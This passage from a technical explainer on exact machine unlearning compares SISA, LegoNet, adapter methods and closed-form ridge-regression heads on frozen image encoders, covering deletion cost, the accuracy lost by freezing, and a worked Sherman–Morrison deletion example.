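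With a ridge-regression head the times are smaller again. Ridge regression minimises squared error plus a penalty on large weights, and an exact formula gives the solution without any epochs. On the same encodings, Bhattacharjee and colleagues retrained the whole head in 0.05 seconds. Splitting the data into ten shards brought a deletion down to 0.006 seconds, a saving that few systems would notice. (Such a head can even delete a record without retraining on the others.)

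When the heads need this little computation, other work can take up most of the deletion time. *Exact Federated Continual Unlearning for Ridge Heads on Frozen Foundation Models* tested ridge heads in a simulated system where 100 clients keep their own data and send only summaries to a server. A step that deleted a fifth of the data took about 45 seconds. The clients' calculations took 6 of those seconds, and coordinating the clients took most of the rest.

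### Deleting several records at once

All these figures are for deleting one record at a time. If a developer handles several requests together, an adapter trained on more than one of the records needs retraining only once, but more adapters need retraining than for a single deletion.

Let $r$ be the number of records in the batch. The calculation is the same as for a batch of deletions in SISA, except that each record affects a share $k/n$ of the modules instead of $1/s$. If the lists are equally long, the expected number of adapters to retrain is about

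$$n\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{k}{n}\right)^r\right).$$

| Records in the batch | Adapters to retrain, $n = 100$ | Visits per epoch, $n = 100$ | Adapters to retrain, $n = 1{,}000$ | Visits per epoch, $n = 1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 (10%) | 50,000 | 10 (1%) | 5,000 |
| 10 | 65 (65%) | 326,000 | 96 (10%) | 48,000 |
| 100 | 100 (100%) | 500,000 | 634 (63%) | 317,000 |

With 100 adapters, ten deletions require retraining about two thirds of the adapters, and a hundred require retraining nearly all of them. SISA with $s = n/k$ shards has to retrain the same share of its modules. Bourtoule and colleagues found that SISA is faster than full retraining only while a batch has fewer than about $3s$ requests, at which point about 95% of shards are affected. The equivalent limit for LegoNet is $3n/k$, or 30 requests with 100 adapters and 300 with 1,000.

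LegoNet loses its advantage over a single linear head at much smaller batches of deletions. Retraining the head means visiting each remaining record once per epoch, so with 50,000 records it takes about 50,000 visits whether one record is deleted or a hundred. With 100 adapters, LegoNet needs as many visits as the head for one deletion and 6.5 times as many for ten. With 1,000 adapters, it needs a tenth as many for one deletion, breaks even between ten and eleven, and needs more than six times as many for a hundred. The break-even batch is roughly $n/k^2$ records.

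Batching still reduces the number of retrainings, though people have to wait longer for their deletions. Handling a hundred requests one by one would require 1,000 adapter retrainings with either 100 or 1,000 adapters. Handling them together requires 100 retrainings with 100 adapters and 634 with 1,000. Batching also keeps the computational saving from the frozen encoder. With stored encodings, an epoch on all 100 adapters takes about 5 billion multiply-accumulates, less than two encoder passes.

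Real requests may also be less scattered than the formula assumes. If one person asks to remove ten similar photos, their encodings probably lie close together and activate many of the same adapters, so deleting them might affect little more than ten adapters instead of 65. SISA's random assignment would spread the same photos over six or seven of its ten shards.

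## Choosing the encoder, and the accuracy lost by freezing it

These savings depend on never retraining the encoder. If someone demands the deletion of a record from the encoder's own training data, the developer needs a new encoder and has to redo every stored encoding, key and adapter that came from the old one. So the first thing to check about an encoder, before its accuracy, is whether anyone could later demand a deletion from its pretraining data.

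### Data that nobody can withdraw

The encoder is usually trained on public data, but Article 17 of the GDPR has no exception for photographs that people have posted openly, and someone who takes down a post may well want it removed from the models too. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes an encoder that Meta built from a pool of about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts. One part of the training set contained 1,689 million of these images, many of which presumably show identifiable people. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-trained Encoders in Self-Supervised Learning Improve Secure and Privacy-preserving Supervised Learning*, used CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the public internet. They assume these images raise no privacy concerns, and their deletion results depend on that assumption.

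Deleting data from a training set this large would be very expensive, because the encoder would have to be retrained. The largest DINOv3 model has 6.7 billion parameters, and its main training run took a million steps of 4,096 images each on 256 GPUs. The smaller DINOv3 models were trained to match the largest one's outputs, so they would need retraining too.

Public datasets are sometimes withdrawn. In December 2023 the non-profit LAION took down LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion links to captioned images, after Stanford researchers found that some of the links led to suspected child abuse material. LAION released a cleaned list the following August, but this did not change the encoders that developers had already trained on the original.

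The alternatives also have problems. A licence helps only if it can't end and if it covers trained models as well as copies of the images. Even then, the photographer or archive grants it, and the people in the pictures keep their own rights. With synthetic images from a generative model, the same question applies to the photographs the model learned from, though conventional computer graphics mostly avoid this. Non-personal data are the safest. For instance, Siméoni and colleagues also trained a version of their encoder on satellite images, in which people are rarely identifiable. But an encoder trained only on satellite images is unlikely to be much use for sorting family photographs.

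A developer who is unsure about the pretraining data can at least prepare to replace the encoder. This requires keeping the original inputs, because encodings from different encoders aren't compatible. Encoding every image again takes about a third as much arithmetic as one epoch of training the whole network. The developer then has to rebuild every key and adapter from the new encodings. This is practical once every few years, but hardly for every deletion request.

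### Why freezing loses accuracy

If the encoder turns two images into the same vector, every head gives them the same prediction, however long it trains. Pretraining preserves the differences that help with the pretraining task and may lose others. A network that learned to tell sports cars from pickup trucks may have discarded the shape of the headlights, which could be the only difference between two model years. Full fine-tuning can learn to detect that shape because it changes the layers that discarded it.

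Often the encoding still contains the difference, but in a form that a linear head can't use. A more complicated head may then help, but no head can recover a difference that the encoder has discarded.

Liu and colleagues measured the loss most cleanly, using the same encoder and data for both methods and searching separately for the best training settings for each. They also trained a smaller network, ResNet-18, from random weights. The table gives test accuracy on STL10 (photographs in 10 classes), CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes).

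| Dataset | Training images | ResNet-18 from scratch | CLIP, frozen, linear head | CLIP, fully fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL10 | 5,000 | 75.5% | 98.5% | 97.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 95.3% | 95.4% | 97.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 100,000 | 51.6% | 75.1% | 78.5% |

Freezing the encoder lowered accuracy by 1.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.4 points on Tiny-ImageNet. On STL10 the frozen encoder was more accurate, and Liu and colleagues suspect that full fine-tuning overfitted by learning peculiarities of the 5,000 training images that don't carry over to new ones. When they deleted 50 images from STL10, retraining the linear head took 59 seconds and repeating full fine-tuning took 9,380 seconds.

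The first column of results shows that a developer whose realistic alternative is to train a network from scratch loses no accuracy by freezing CLIP, and gains more than 20 points on two of the three datasets.

### Freezing compared with splitting

Splitting the data also lowers accuracy, and Yu and colleagues used a system called FixSISA to separate this effect from that of freezing the encoder. FixSISA uses the same random shards as SISA, but all its sub-models share one frozen encoder and only their heads are trained. Both systems start from the same ResNet-34 pretrained on ImageNet, so they differ only in whether the encoder keeps training.

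| Shards | CIFAR-10: SISA | FixSISA | Effect of freezing | CIFAR-100: SISA | FixSISA | Effect of freezing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91.66% | 88.32% | −3.34 | 75.84% | 69.39% | −6.45 |
| 20 | 90.10% | 87.00% | −3.10 | 72.94% | 67.42% | −5.52 |
| 50 | 81.27% | 85.23% | +3.96 | 64.20% | 64.36% | +0.16 |
| 100 | 72.88% | 83.76% | +10.88 | 47.15% | 62.44% | +15.29 |

With ten shards, freezing the encoder costs 3 to 6 points. With a hundred, it gains 11 to 15.

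Yu and colleagues attribute the reversal to overfitting, which is plausible given how many weights SISA trains per image. With 100 shards, each sub-model has 500 images. Training a SISA sub-model adjusts 21.3 million weights, about 42,600 per image, while training a FixSISA head for CIFAR-10 adjusts about ten per image. With so many weights, the SISA sub-model can fit its 500 images in countless ways, most of which are useless on new images.

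Still, I would not treat overfitting as the whole story on this evidence alone, because fine-tuning on small samples doesn't always go badly.

Liu and colleagues trained 1,000 classifiers on STL10, each on a random sample of at most 1,000 images, and combined their votes. The ensemble reached 98.2% with full fine-tuning and 97.9% with linear heads on a frozen encoder. CLIP probably needed less changing than an ImageNet ResNet, but they had also searched for good training settings at these sample sizes, so some of SISA's collapse may come from its training settings. Testing each SISA sub-model on the shard it was trained on would help identify the cause. Near-perfect accuracy would suggest overfitting, and low accuracy would suggest too little training. Even where fine-tuning works, it takes too much storage to suit a system with many sub-models. The 1,000 fine-tuned classifiers took up about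 338 GB, compared with 21.5 MB for the 1,000 heads.

A ResNet-34 with all its weights trained on all the data reached 95.97% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 80.98% on CIFAR-100. LegoNet with 100 adapters reached 90.11% and 72.44%, which is 5.9 and 8.5 points lower. Yu and colleagues attribute the loss to the fixed encoder and write that the ensemble of adapters largely recovers it. But none of their tables reports the accuracy of a single linear head trained on all the data with the same frozen encoder. Without that figure, readers can't tell how much the adapters recover, or whether one head would do just as well with the same computation per deletion.

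### How well the encoder matches the task

Dukler and colleagues used a frozen transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 categories. With adapters trained on all the data, it reached 94.3% accuracy on Caltech-256, which contains everyday objects much like those in ImageNet. It reached 75.7% on Stanford Cars, which classifies cars by make, model and year.

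Part of that difference comes from the task, since telling 196 kinds of car apart is harder than telling a car from a teapot. But two other results suggest that the encoder accounts for much of it. Dukler and colleagues also tried a classifier that needs almost no training, which averages the encodings of each class and assigns a new image to the nearest average. It reached 93.2% on Caltech-256 but only 41.0% on Stanford Cars, so the encoder separates everyday objects much better than it separates kinds of car. Siméoni and colleagues report that a linear head on the frozen DINOv3 encoder reaches 95.0% on Stanford Cars, so a frozen encoder can separate these cars if it learned the relevant details in pretraining.

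Splitting the data also lowers accuracy more when the encoder is poorly matched to the task. Dividing the data at random into eight shards reduced accuracy on Stanford Cars from 75.7% to 55.8%, but on Caltech-256 by less than a point. Dukler and colleagues suggest that a well-matched encoder already contains most of the information that would be gained by training on samples from different shards together.

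### What better encoders change

LegoNet's encoder was modest even for 2022, and newer encoders have changed the comparison. The next table shows it alongside two encoders from Meta, each with a single head trained on all the data.

| System | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, all weights trained | 95.97% | 80.98% |
| ResNet-34, frozen, LegoNet with 100 adapters | 90.11% | 72.44% |
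| DINOv2 (base size), frozen, one ridge head | 98.0% | 86.4% |
| DINOv3 (largest size), frozen, one linear head | 99.6% | 96.0% |

The DINOv2 row comes from *Exact Federated Continual Unlearning for Ridge Heads on Frozen Foundation Models*. A single head on DINOv2 beats LegoNet by 8 points on CIFAR-10 and 14 on CIFAR-100, and it also beats the ResNet-34 with all its weights trainable. On these datasets, switching to a better encoder raises accuracy more than any change to the adapters on the old one could.

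Fine-tuning such encoders adds little accuracy on familiar photographs. *DINOv2* (2023) reports only modest gains from it on ImageNet over a linear head. In object detection, where the model has to find and label every object in a picture, Siméoni and colleagues scored 65.6 on the COCO benchmark with a frozen DINOv3, against 65.4 for the best fully fine-tuned rival. But their detector has 100 million trainable parameters, nearly five times as many as a whole ResNet-34, so deleting data from it would require substantial training.

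These benchmarks may also overstate how well the encoders would work on a company's private archive. To build DINOv3's training set, Siméoni and colleagues searched their pool for images similar to those in selected datasets, so that the set would cover concepts useful for later tasks. A tenth of the training batches came from ImageNet itself. The training images won't have been chosen to match the company's archive in this way.

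Chest X-rays are a harder test. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues, 2025) compares the largest DINOv3 model, frozen, with fully fine-tuned networks of 86 to 89 million parameters, about one seventy-fifth its size. None of the encoders was pretrained on medical images. The scores are AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random X-ray with a given finding above a random one without it, so guessing scores 50%. These are the results at 512 by 512 pixels for six of the seven datasets.

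| Dataset | Training images | Frozen DINOv3 | Fine-tuned, lowest of five | Fine-tuned, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedi-CXR (children) | 7,728 | 69.4% | 73.6% | 74.1% |
| VinDr-CXR | 15,000 | 86.8% | 86.4% | 90.5% |
| ChestX-ray14 | 77,870 | 77.7% | 79.5% | 82.3% |
| CheXpert | 115,449 | 78.9% | 80.7% | 82.5% |
| UKA-CXR | 137,902 | 85.4% | 88.0% | 88.5% |
| MIMIC-CXR | 153,255 | 78.9% | 81.2% | 82.7% |

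The frozen encoder is 3 to 5 points behind the best of the five fine-tuned networks on every dataset. Choosing the best of five slightly favours fine-tuning, but even the worst of them beats the frozen encoder on every dataset except VinDr-CXR. The children's dataset is not much larger than STL10, where freezing helped, but fine-tuning is 4.7 points better on it. A small training set is therefore no reason to expect freezing to be harmless when the encoder is this poorly matched to the data.

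One way to recover accuracy with less computation than unfreezing the encoder is to encode the images at a higher resolution. Going from 224 to 512 pixels raised the frozen encoder's score by 4 points on VinDr-CXR and by about 2 on ChestX-ray14, CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR and UKA-CXR. The developer does the extra computation only once per image, and the stored encodings stay the same size, so deletions take no more computation than before.

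Another option is to pretrain, or continue pretraining, on external data from the same field, as Yu and colleagues recommend. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues have some indirect evidence that this would work for X-rays. Networks they trained on MIMIC-CXR lost only 0.9 to 2.7 points when tested on X-rays from other institutions, so a network learns much from one hospital's images that is useful at another. A hospital could fine-tune an encoder on public X-rays, freeze it, and train only heads on its own patients' images. Nobody in these studies tried exactly that. It may also violate the first requirement, because the best-matched data for a medical task are other patients' scans, and those patients may have deletion rights too.

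Once the encodings are stored, the computation needed to delete data depends on their length, not on the size of the encoder. The largest DINOv3 model outputs 4,096 numbers per image where ResNet-34 outputs 512, so a linear head has eight times as many weights and each sample visit takes eight times as much arithmetic. The DINOv3 encodings of CIFAR-10 would take up 819 MB. A larger encoder adds more computation in everyday use than in deletion, because it has to run on every new input.

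### Measuring the loss before committing

Published figures don't reliably predict how much accuracy a developer will lose by freezing the encoder on a private dataset, but the developer can measure the loss directly with three training runs that use the same training data and test set.

1. Fine-tune the whole network on all the data. Call its test accuracy $A_{\text{full}}$.
2. Freeze the encoder and train one head on all the data, which gives $A_{\text{head}}$. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) does this in two stages, saving the encodings to disk and then fitting a logistic regression to them.
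3. Train the planned system, with the data divided among its adapters, on the same stored encodings. This gives $A_{\text{split}}$.

The total loss then divides into two parts:

$$A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{split}} = \underbrace{(A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{head}})}_{\text{freezing}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{head}} - A_{\text{split}})}_{\text{splitting}}.$$

Either part of the accuracy loss can be negative. Freezing improved accuracy on STL10, and a system like LegoNet could in principle beat a single linear head because its class boundaries can be nonlinear.

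Liu and colleagues' results allow a rough version of this calculation, with their ensemble of 1,000 linear heads as the split system. On CIFAR-10, freezing the encoder lowers accuracy by 1.9 points, from 97.3% to 95.4%, and splitting the data lowers it by another 4.7 points, to 90.7%. On Tiny-ImageNet the losses are 3.4 and 12.2 points. Liu and colleagues chose the sample sizes to resist planted data, which probably makes the splitting loss larger than it needs to be. Even so, a developer with these numbers should look at how the data are divided before worrying about the frozen encoder.

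Each run needs its own search for good training settings, because a badly tuned run with an unfrozen encoder can hide the accuracy lost by freezing. The test set also has to be large enough. With 10,000 test images and an accuracy near 90%, the standard error is 0.3 points, so a half-point difference between two systems is weak evidence that one is better.

The first run produces a network whose every weight depends on deletable data, so the developer has to destroy that network after the measurement and must never use it as the frozen encoder. Picking an encoder by its accuracy on deletable data also makes the choice depend on those data, as picking a learning rate this way does. Running the comparison on external data from the same field, if such data exist, avoids both problems.

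If most of the accuracy loss comes from splitting the training data, the developer can use fewer, larger parts or a single head. If most of it comes from freezing the encoder, adding more linear heads is unlikely to help much, since they all receive the same encodings. The developer then needs a better-matched encoder, or adapters that can change the encodings.

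## Choosing the part that is trained

Adapters that change the encodings can recover accuracy, but they make each deletion require more computation. The options range from class averages, which need no training, to small modules in every layer of the encoder.

### Modules inside and outside the encoder

Most recent encoders are transformers. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, represents each patch as a vector called a token, and updates all the tokens in every layer. ViT-L/16, a common model with 304 million parameters, turns a 224-by-224-pixel image into 197 tokens of 1,024 numbers each. A head usually receives the encoding as a single vector, such as the average of the final tokens, so details that appear in only a few patches may be lost.

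Two popular kinds of adapter work inside the encoder. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps a large weight matrix fixed and adds to it the product of two thin trainable matrices, which together have far fewer entries than it does. Prompt tuning inserts trainable tokens alongside the image's own. Both change what later layers compute, and training either one requires propagating gradients back through the encoder.

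Dukler, Achille and colleagues (2023), in *Your representations are in the network*, developed an adapter that stays outside. (Several of them also worked on SAFE.) InCA, short for introspective cross-attention, takes the tokens $z_1, \dots, z_T$ from one layer of the frozen encoder and sends nothing back. It computes a weighted average of them, with weights that depend on a trainable query vector $q$. Leaving out a scaling constant,

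$$a_t = \frac{\exp(q^\top Q z_t)}{\sum_{u} \exp(q^\top Q z_u)}, \qquad v = \sum_{t} a_t V z_t,$$

where $Q$ and $V$ are trainable matrices. A linear head then classifies $v$. Training can give high weights to the patches that show an aircraft's engines, for example, and low weights to the sky, whereas a plain average counts them all equally.

The InCA paper compares these options on 11 image datasets, all with the same pretrained ViT-L/16. The table gives test error, so lower is better.

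| What is trained | Parameters trained | Mean of 11 datasets | Aircraft | Stanford Cars | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 100% | 10.0% | 14.9% | 8.1% | 5.9% |
| LoRA | 2.4% | 11.3% | 16.6% | 8.4% | 4.3% |
| Prompts in every layer | 0.8% | 12.3% | 21.7% | 9.2% | 7.3% |
| InCA, best layer | 1.3% | 9.8% | 15.6% | 7.7% | 5.4% |
| InCA, last layer | 1.3% | 11.5% | 21.9% | 10.2% | 5.8% |
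| Three-layer network on the encoding | 2.8% | 17.7% | 47.4% | 31.4% | 5.7% |
| Linear head on the encoding | 0.1% | 21.9% | 67.4% | 47.2% | 5.3% |

The linear head's poor average comes mostly from a few datasets, such as aircraft models, where it gets two thirds of the images wrong. It beats full fine-tuning on dog breeds and is within 0.1 points of it on indoor scenes (not in the table).

In the aircraft column, a bigger head on the same encoding reduces the error from 67.4% to 47.4%. Replacing the plain average with attention, still on the last layer, reduces it to 21.9%, and moving to a better layer reduces it to 15.6%. So most of the information the linear head lacked was in the last layer's tokens, but averaging them had hidden it.

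The best-layer figures slightly overstate InCA's performance because they come from the best of 26 adapters, on 13 layers with two learning rates each. The last-layer row is a safer guide to what an exact system could achieve, unless the layer can be chosen using external data.

A better encoder may make the adapter unnecessary. With a linear head on the largest DINOv3 model, Siméoni and colleagues get an error of 5% on Stanford Cars, lower than any error in the table.

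### What each retraining has to repeat

A transformer applies nearly all its weights to every token, so one forward pass of ViT-L/16 takes about $304 \text{ million} \times 197$, or 60 billion, multiply-accumulates. Full fine-tuning takes roughly three times that each time it processes a sample. LoRA trains 2.4% of the parameters and avoids computing gradients for the frozen weights, but it still has to propagate gradients back through the layers. It therefore takes about twice the arithmetic of a forward pass, or about a third less than full fine-tuning.

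These are rough estimates for a task with 100 classes, at four bytes per stored number:

| What is trained | Stored per image | Multiply-accumulates per sample visit |
|---|---|---|
| Linear head | 4 KB | 0.2 million |
| InCA on one layer | 807 KB | 0.8 billion |
| LoRA or prompts in every layer | only the image | 120 billion |
| Whole network | only the image | 180 billion |

Storing activations (the outputs of the layers) isn't useful if every layer has LoRA modules or prompts, because each training step changes the activations. If only the last few layers have LoRA modules, a developer can store the activations that enter the first of those layers. Some systems for language models train LoRA layer by layer.

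InCA's inputs never change, so the developer can store them. Dukler and colleagues did this for the roughly 8,000 training images of Stanford Cars, and 30 epochs of training then took 30 seconds. The stored inputs take up a lot of space, because InCA needs all 197 tokens per image where a linear head needs one vector. CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would take up 40 GB for a single layer.

Even without stored activations, InCA trains faster than prompt tuning. On one GPU, training with ViT-L/16 took 2.0 hours for InCA and 5.8 hours for prompt tuning. With ViT-H/14, which has about twice as many parameters, InCA took 2.5 hours and prompt tuning took 55.8 hours, partly because its memory use required smaller batches.

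A variant called Open-InCA gives each class its own query and head vector, so a developer can drop a class by deleting those two vectors. This removes the class's data completely only if the matrices shared by all classes were never trained on that data. Keeping the shared matrices fixed makes the classes independent, but it raised the mean error on eight datasets from 9.1% to 14.1%.

### Class averages

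One option that needs little computation is to represent each class by the average of its encodings and assign a new input to the class with the most similar average. The system stores a sum and a count for each class. To delete a record, it subtracts the record's encoding from the sum and one from the count, which leaves the average of the remaining records.

This method has a weakness, which is that it treats all directions in the space of encodings alike. *RanPAC* (McDonnell, Gong and colleagues, 2023) tested it on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 kinds of object. The averages of different classes were highly correlated. They pointed in similar directions, so an image could be nearly as similar to a wrong class as to the right one. Correcting for the correlations among the encodings raised accuracy on the training images from 64% to 75%. The corrected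 classifier is a form of ridge regression, and training data can still be deleted from it by subtraction.

### The ridge-regression head

Let $f_i$ be the encoding of training sample $i$, a column of $d$ numbers, and let $y_i$ be its label, a column with a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Stack the $N$ encodings as the rows of a matrix $F$ and the labels as the rows of $Y$. A linear head is a matrix $W$ with one column per class, and its scores for the whole training set are $FW$. (To give each class a constant, append a 1 to every encoding.)

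Ridge regression chooses the $W$ that minimises

$$\lVert Y - FW \rVert^2 + \gamma \lVert W \rVert^2,$$

where the double bars mean the sum of squared entries and $\gamma > 0$ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. At the minimum the gradient is zero:

$$-2F^\top(Y - FW) + 2\gamma W = 0.$$

Collecting the terms in $W$ gives $(F^\top F + \gamma I)W = F^\top Y$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Write $S = F^\top F$ and $G = F^\top Y$. Then

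$$W = (S + \gamma I)^{-1} G.$$

The inverse always exists. For any nonzero vector $u$, $u^\top S u$ is a sum of squares, so it can't be negative, and adding $\gamma I$ to $S$ makes it strictly positive. The loss is strictly convex, so this $W$ is its only minimum.

Multiplying out the two matrix products shows that both are sums over samples:

$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i f_i^\top, \qquad G = \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i y_i^\top.$$

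The head depends on the training data only through these two sums, and each record contributes one term to both. To delete a record with encoding $f$ and label $y$, the system subtracts $ff^\top$ from $S$ and $fy^\top$ from $G$, then solves for $W$ again without rereading the other records.

Solving again takes about $d^3/3$ multiply-accumulates. There is a shortcut for systems that also store the inverse, $T = (S + \gamma I)^{-1}$. The Sherman–Morrison formula gives the new inverse and the new head directly:

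$$T' = T + \frac{T f f^\top T}{1 - f^\top T f}, \qquad W' = W - \frac{T f\,(y^\top - f^\top W)}{1 - f^\top T f}.$$

The bracket in the second formula is the head's error on the deleted record. If the head fits the record perfectly, deleting it doesn't change the weights. A record unlike any other makes the denominator close to zero, so deleting it can change the weights a lot.

For $r$ records at once, stack their encodings as the rows of $U$ and their labels as the rows of $Y_U$. The Woodbury formula is the general version:

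$$T' = T + T U^\top (I - U T U^\top)^{-1} U T, \qquad W' = W - T' U^\top (Y_U - U W).$$

It inverts an $r \times r$ matrix, while a fresh solution works with a $d \times d$ one, so it helps when $r$ is much smaller than $d$.

The Sherman–Morrison update takes less computation than a fresh solution, but the difference hardly matters at ordinary sizes. With $d = 768$, the update takes just over one million multiply-accumulates and a fresh solution about 150 million, both less than a single ResNet-34 pass. Rebuilding $S$ from 50,000 stored encodings takes about 30 billion, roughly what the base-size DINOv2 encoder uses for one or two images.

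### One deletion by hand

Four photos of cats and dogs have two-dimensional encodings. With only two classes, one column of weights is enough, so cats are labeled $+1$ and dogs $-1$, and the sign of the score gives the predicted class. Let $\gamma = 1$.

| Photo | Encoding | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | cat, +1 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | cat, +1 |
| 3 | (0, 1) | dog, −1 |
| 4 | (1, 2) | dog, −1 |

Adding up the four terms gives

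$$S + \gamma I = \begin{pmatrix} 7 & 4 \\ 4 & 7 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ -2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix} 2/3 \\ -2/3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A new photo at (3, 4) scores $3 \times \tfrac{2}{3} - 4 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = -0.67$, so the answer is "dog".

Now the owner of photo 4 asks for its deletion. Its term in $S$ is $\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$ and its term in $G$ is $\begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ -2 \end{pmatrix}$. Subtracting them leaves

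$$S' + \gamma I = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 2 \\ 2 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G' = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W' = \begin{pmatrix} 9/14 \\ -6/14 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The photo at (3, 4) now scores $+0.21$, and the answer changes to "cat".

The Sherman–Morrison formula gives the same weights. Here $Tf = (-1, 10)/33$ and $1 - f^\top T f = 14/33$. The old head gave photo 4 a score of $-2/3$ where the label was $-1$, an error of $-1/3$. The update is therefore

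$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 2/3 \\ -2/3 \end{pmatrix} + \frac{1}{3} \cdot \frac{1}{14}\begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 10 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 9/14 \\ -6/14 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Retraining from scratch on photos 1 to 3 means adding up three terms, which gives the same $S'$ and $G'$ and therefore the same $W'$.

Ridge regression involves no random starting point and no shuffling, so we can define exact unlearning by comparing two sets of weights rather than two distributions of models. An auditor who has the remaining data can refit the head and check that the weights match, which isn't possible with a network trained by gradient descent.

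### Agreement with retraining on real data

Quan, Wu and Montana tested this method in *Exact Federated Continual Unlearning for Ridge Heads on Frozen Foundation Models*. Their 100 simulated clients send contributions to $S$ and $G$, which the server adds up. One version of the server solves for $W$ from scratch after each request, and another updates the stored inverse. The table compares their ridge head with a linear head trained by gradient descent across the clients, using the same frozen encoder.

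| Dataset | Task | Ridge head | Gradient-trained head |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 kinds of object | 98.0% | 97.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 kinds of object | 86.4% | 85.7% |
| FeMNIST | handwritten characters | 80.8% | 76.2% |
| Sentiment140 | mood of tweets | 82.9% | 82.6% |

Squared error is an unusual loss for classification, but it did no harm here. The comparison isn't quite fair to gradient descent, which ran on unevenly distributed data for a limited number of rounds, while the ridge sums don't depend on how the data are distributed.

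In a stream of 200 single deletions from CIFAR-10, both versions took orders of magnitude less time in total than methods that retrain the head. Two of those methods can skip retraining for many requests, but the occasional retraining still accounted for most of their total time.

Numerical precision limits how closely the weights agree with those from retraining. Quan, Wu and Montana measured this on FeMNIST by comparing weights computed through 10, 50 or 100 clients with weights computed centrally. When the server used 64-bit numbers, the relative difference was about $10^{-9}$. With 32-bit numbers, it was about $10^{-4}$ for the version that updates the inverse and $5 \times 10^{-3}$ for the version that solves from scratch. That test involved no deletions, but they also compared the weights after 200 deletions, and after adding the same points back, and found only small deviations.

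A half-percent difference in the weights is too large to call the result exact, so the sums should be computed in 64-bit arithmetic even if the encoder runs in 32-bit. Repeated updates to the inverse also accumulate rounding errors, and the paper recommends solving from scratch whenever the matrix $I - UTU^\top$ becomes ill-conditioned. To avoid any rounding error in the sums, a developer could first round the encodings to integers, which computers add and subtract exactly as long as the totals don't overflow.

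Bookkeeping mistakes are a bigger danger than rounding. If the system subtracts a record twice, or subtracts an encoding that differs from the one it added, the sums become wrong, usually without causing an error. Storing the encodings and marking each one as deleted when its term is subtracted avoids both mistakes.

### Deleting when the other data are gone

The subtraction needs only the deleted record's own encoding and label. *Towards Efficient and Exact Forgetting Services in Pre-Trained-Model-based Continual Learning* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses this property for systems that learn from a stream of data and then discard it. Its method, Analytic Continual Unlearning, keeps the head $W$ and the inverse $T$. Given the records to delete, it encodes them and applies the Woodbury formula. SISA and LegoNet can't do this because they retrain on the remaining data.

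The experiments used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On every measure, including the weights and test accuracy, the difference from a retrained head was zero to two decimal places. The researchers also ran seven approximate methods. After 25 requests on CIFAR-10, their test accuracy differed from a retrained model's by 4 to 79 points.

Deleting 10,000 CIFAR-100 images took 12.68 seconds in 25 requests and 18.16 seconds in 50. Huang and colleagues describe this as more than 10,000 times faster than retraining from scratch, which takes about an hour and a half per request. For a frozen encoder, the fairer comparison is with refitting only the head. Bhattacharjee and colleagues needed 0.05 seconds for a refit, so 25 refits would take about 1.25 seconds. The hardware and encodings differ, and the 12.68 seconds may well include running the encoder on the deleted images. Still, the advantage of this method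 over refitting is mainly that it works without the remaining data, not that it is faster.

The guarantee also doesn't cover every training image in these experiments. Before freezing the encoder, the researchers fine-tuned it on a separate part of the same dataset. The formulas can't delete those images, so a real system would have to fine-tune its encoder on images that nobody can withdraw.

A developer who discards the data can't switch to a better encoder or rebuild the sums to clear rounding errors, and depends on the requester to supply the record again in exactly its original form.

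Old copies of the matrices are also a privacy risk. Huang and colleagues prove that nobody can fully reconstruct the remaining data from the current $T$ and $W$ alone. But someone with copies of $T$ from before and after a single deletion can invert both and subtract to get $ff^\top$, which reveals the deleted encoding up to its sign. Deleting a record therefore also requires deleting any back-ups of $S$, $G$ and $T$.

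### What more adapters would have to add

A ridge head avoids SISA's trade-off between accuracy and deletions that take little compute. If a developer keeps separate sums for ten shards, or for each customer, adding them gives the same $S$ and $G$ as summing over all the data at once, and so the same head. The developer can therefore train one ridge head on all the data, without shards to reduce the compute for deletion or an ensemble to recover the accuracy lost by sharding.

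*Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics* (Tavory, Gade and colleagues, 2026) compares an ensemble with a single head on two text datasets, using the same frozen encoder for both. The ensemble, five linear heads trained on separate shards and combined by majority vote, reached 89.5% accuracy on AG News (news stories in four topics) and 83.5% on SST-2 (positive and negative film reviews). A single ridge head reached 89.5% and 83.7%. The ensemble was no more accurate, and deleting a record from it requires retraining a head.

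More adapters are therefore worth having only if they improve accuracy where a linear least-squares head does badly. Such a head does badly in several cases, some of which can be remedied with less compute than an ensemble needs.

A linear head cannot follow a curved class boundary in the encoder's output. LegoNet can, but McDonnell and colleagues use a simpler method. They multiply each encoding by a fixed random matrix to get a longer vector, apply a nonlinear function to every entry, and fit the closed-form head to the result. In their ImageNet-R example, 2,000 random features gave higher training accuracy than a linear head trained by gradient descent on all the classes together. The random layer doesn't depend on the data, so deletion by subtraction remains exact. The method is limited by the size of $S$, which grows with the square of the vector's length. At 10,000 features, $S$ takes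 up 800 MB in 64-bit numbers, and solving for $W$ takes about 330 billion multiply-accumulates.

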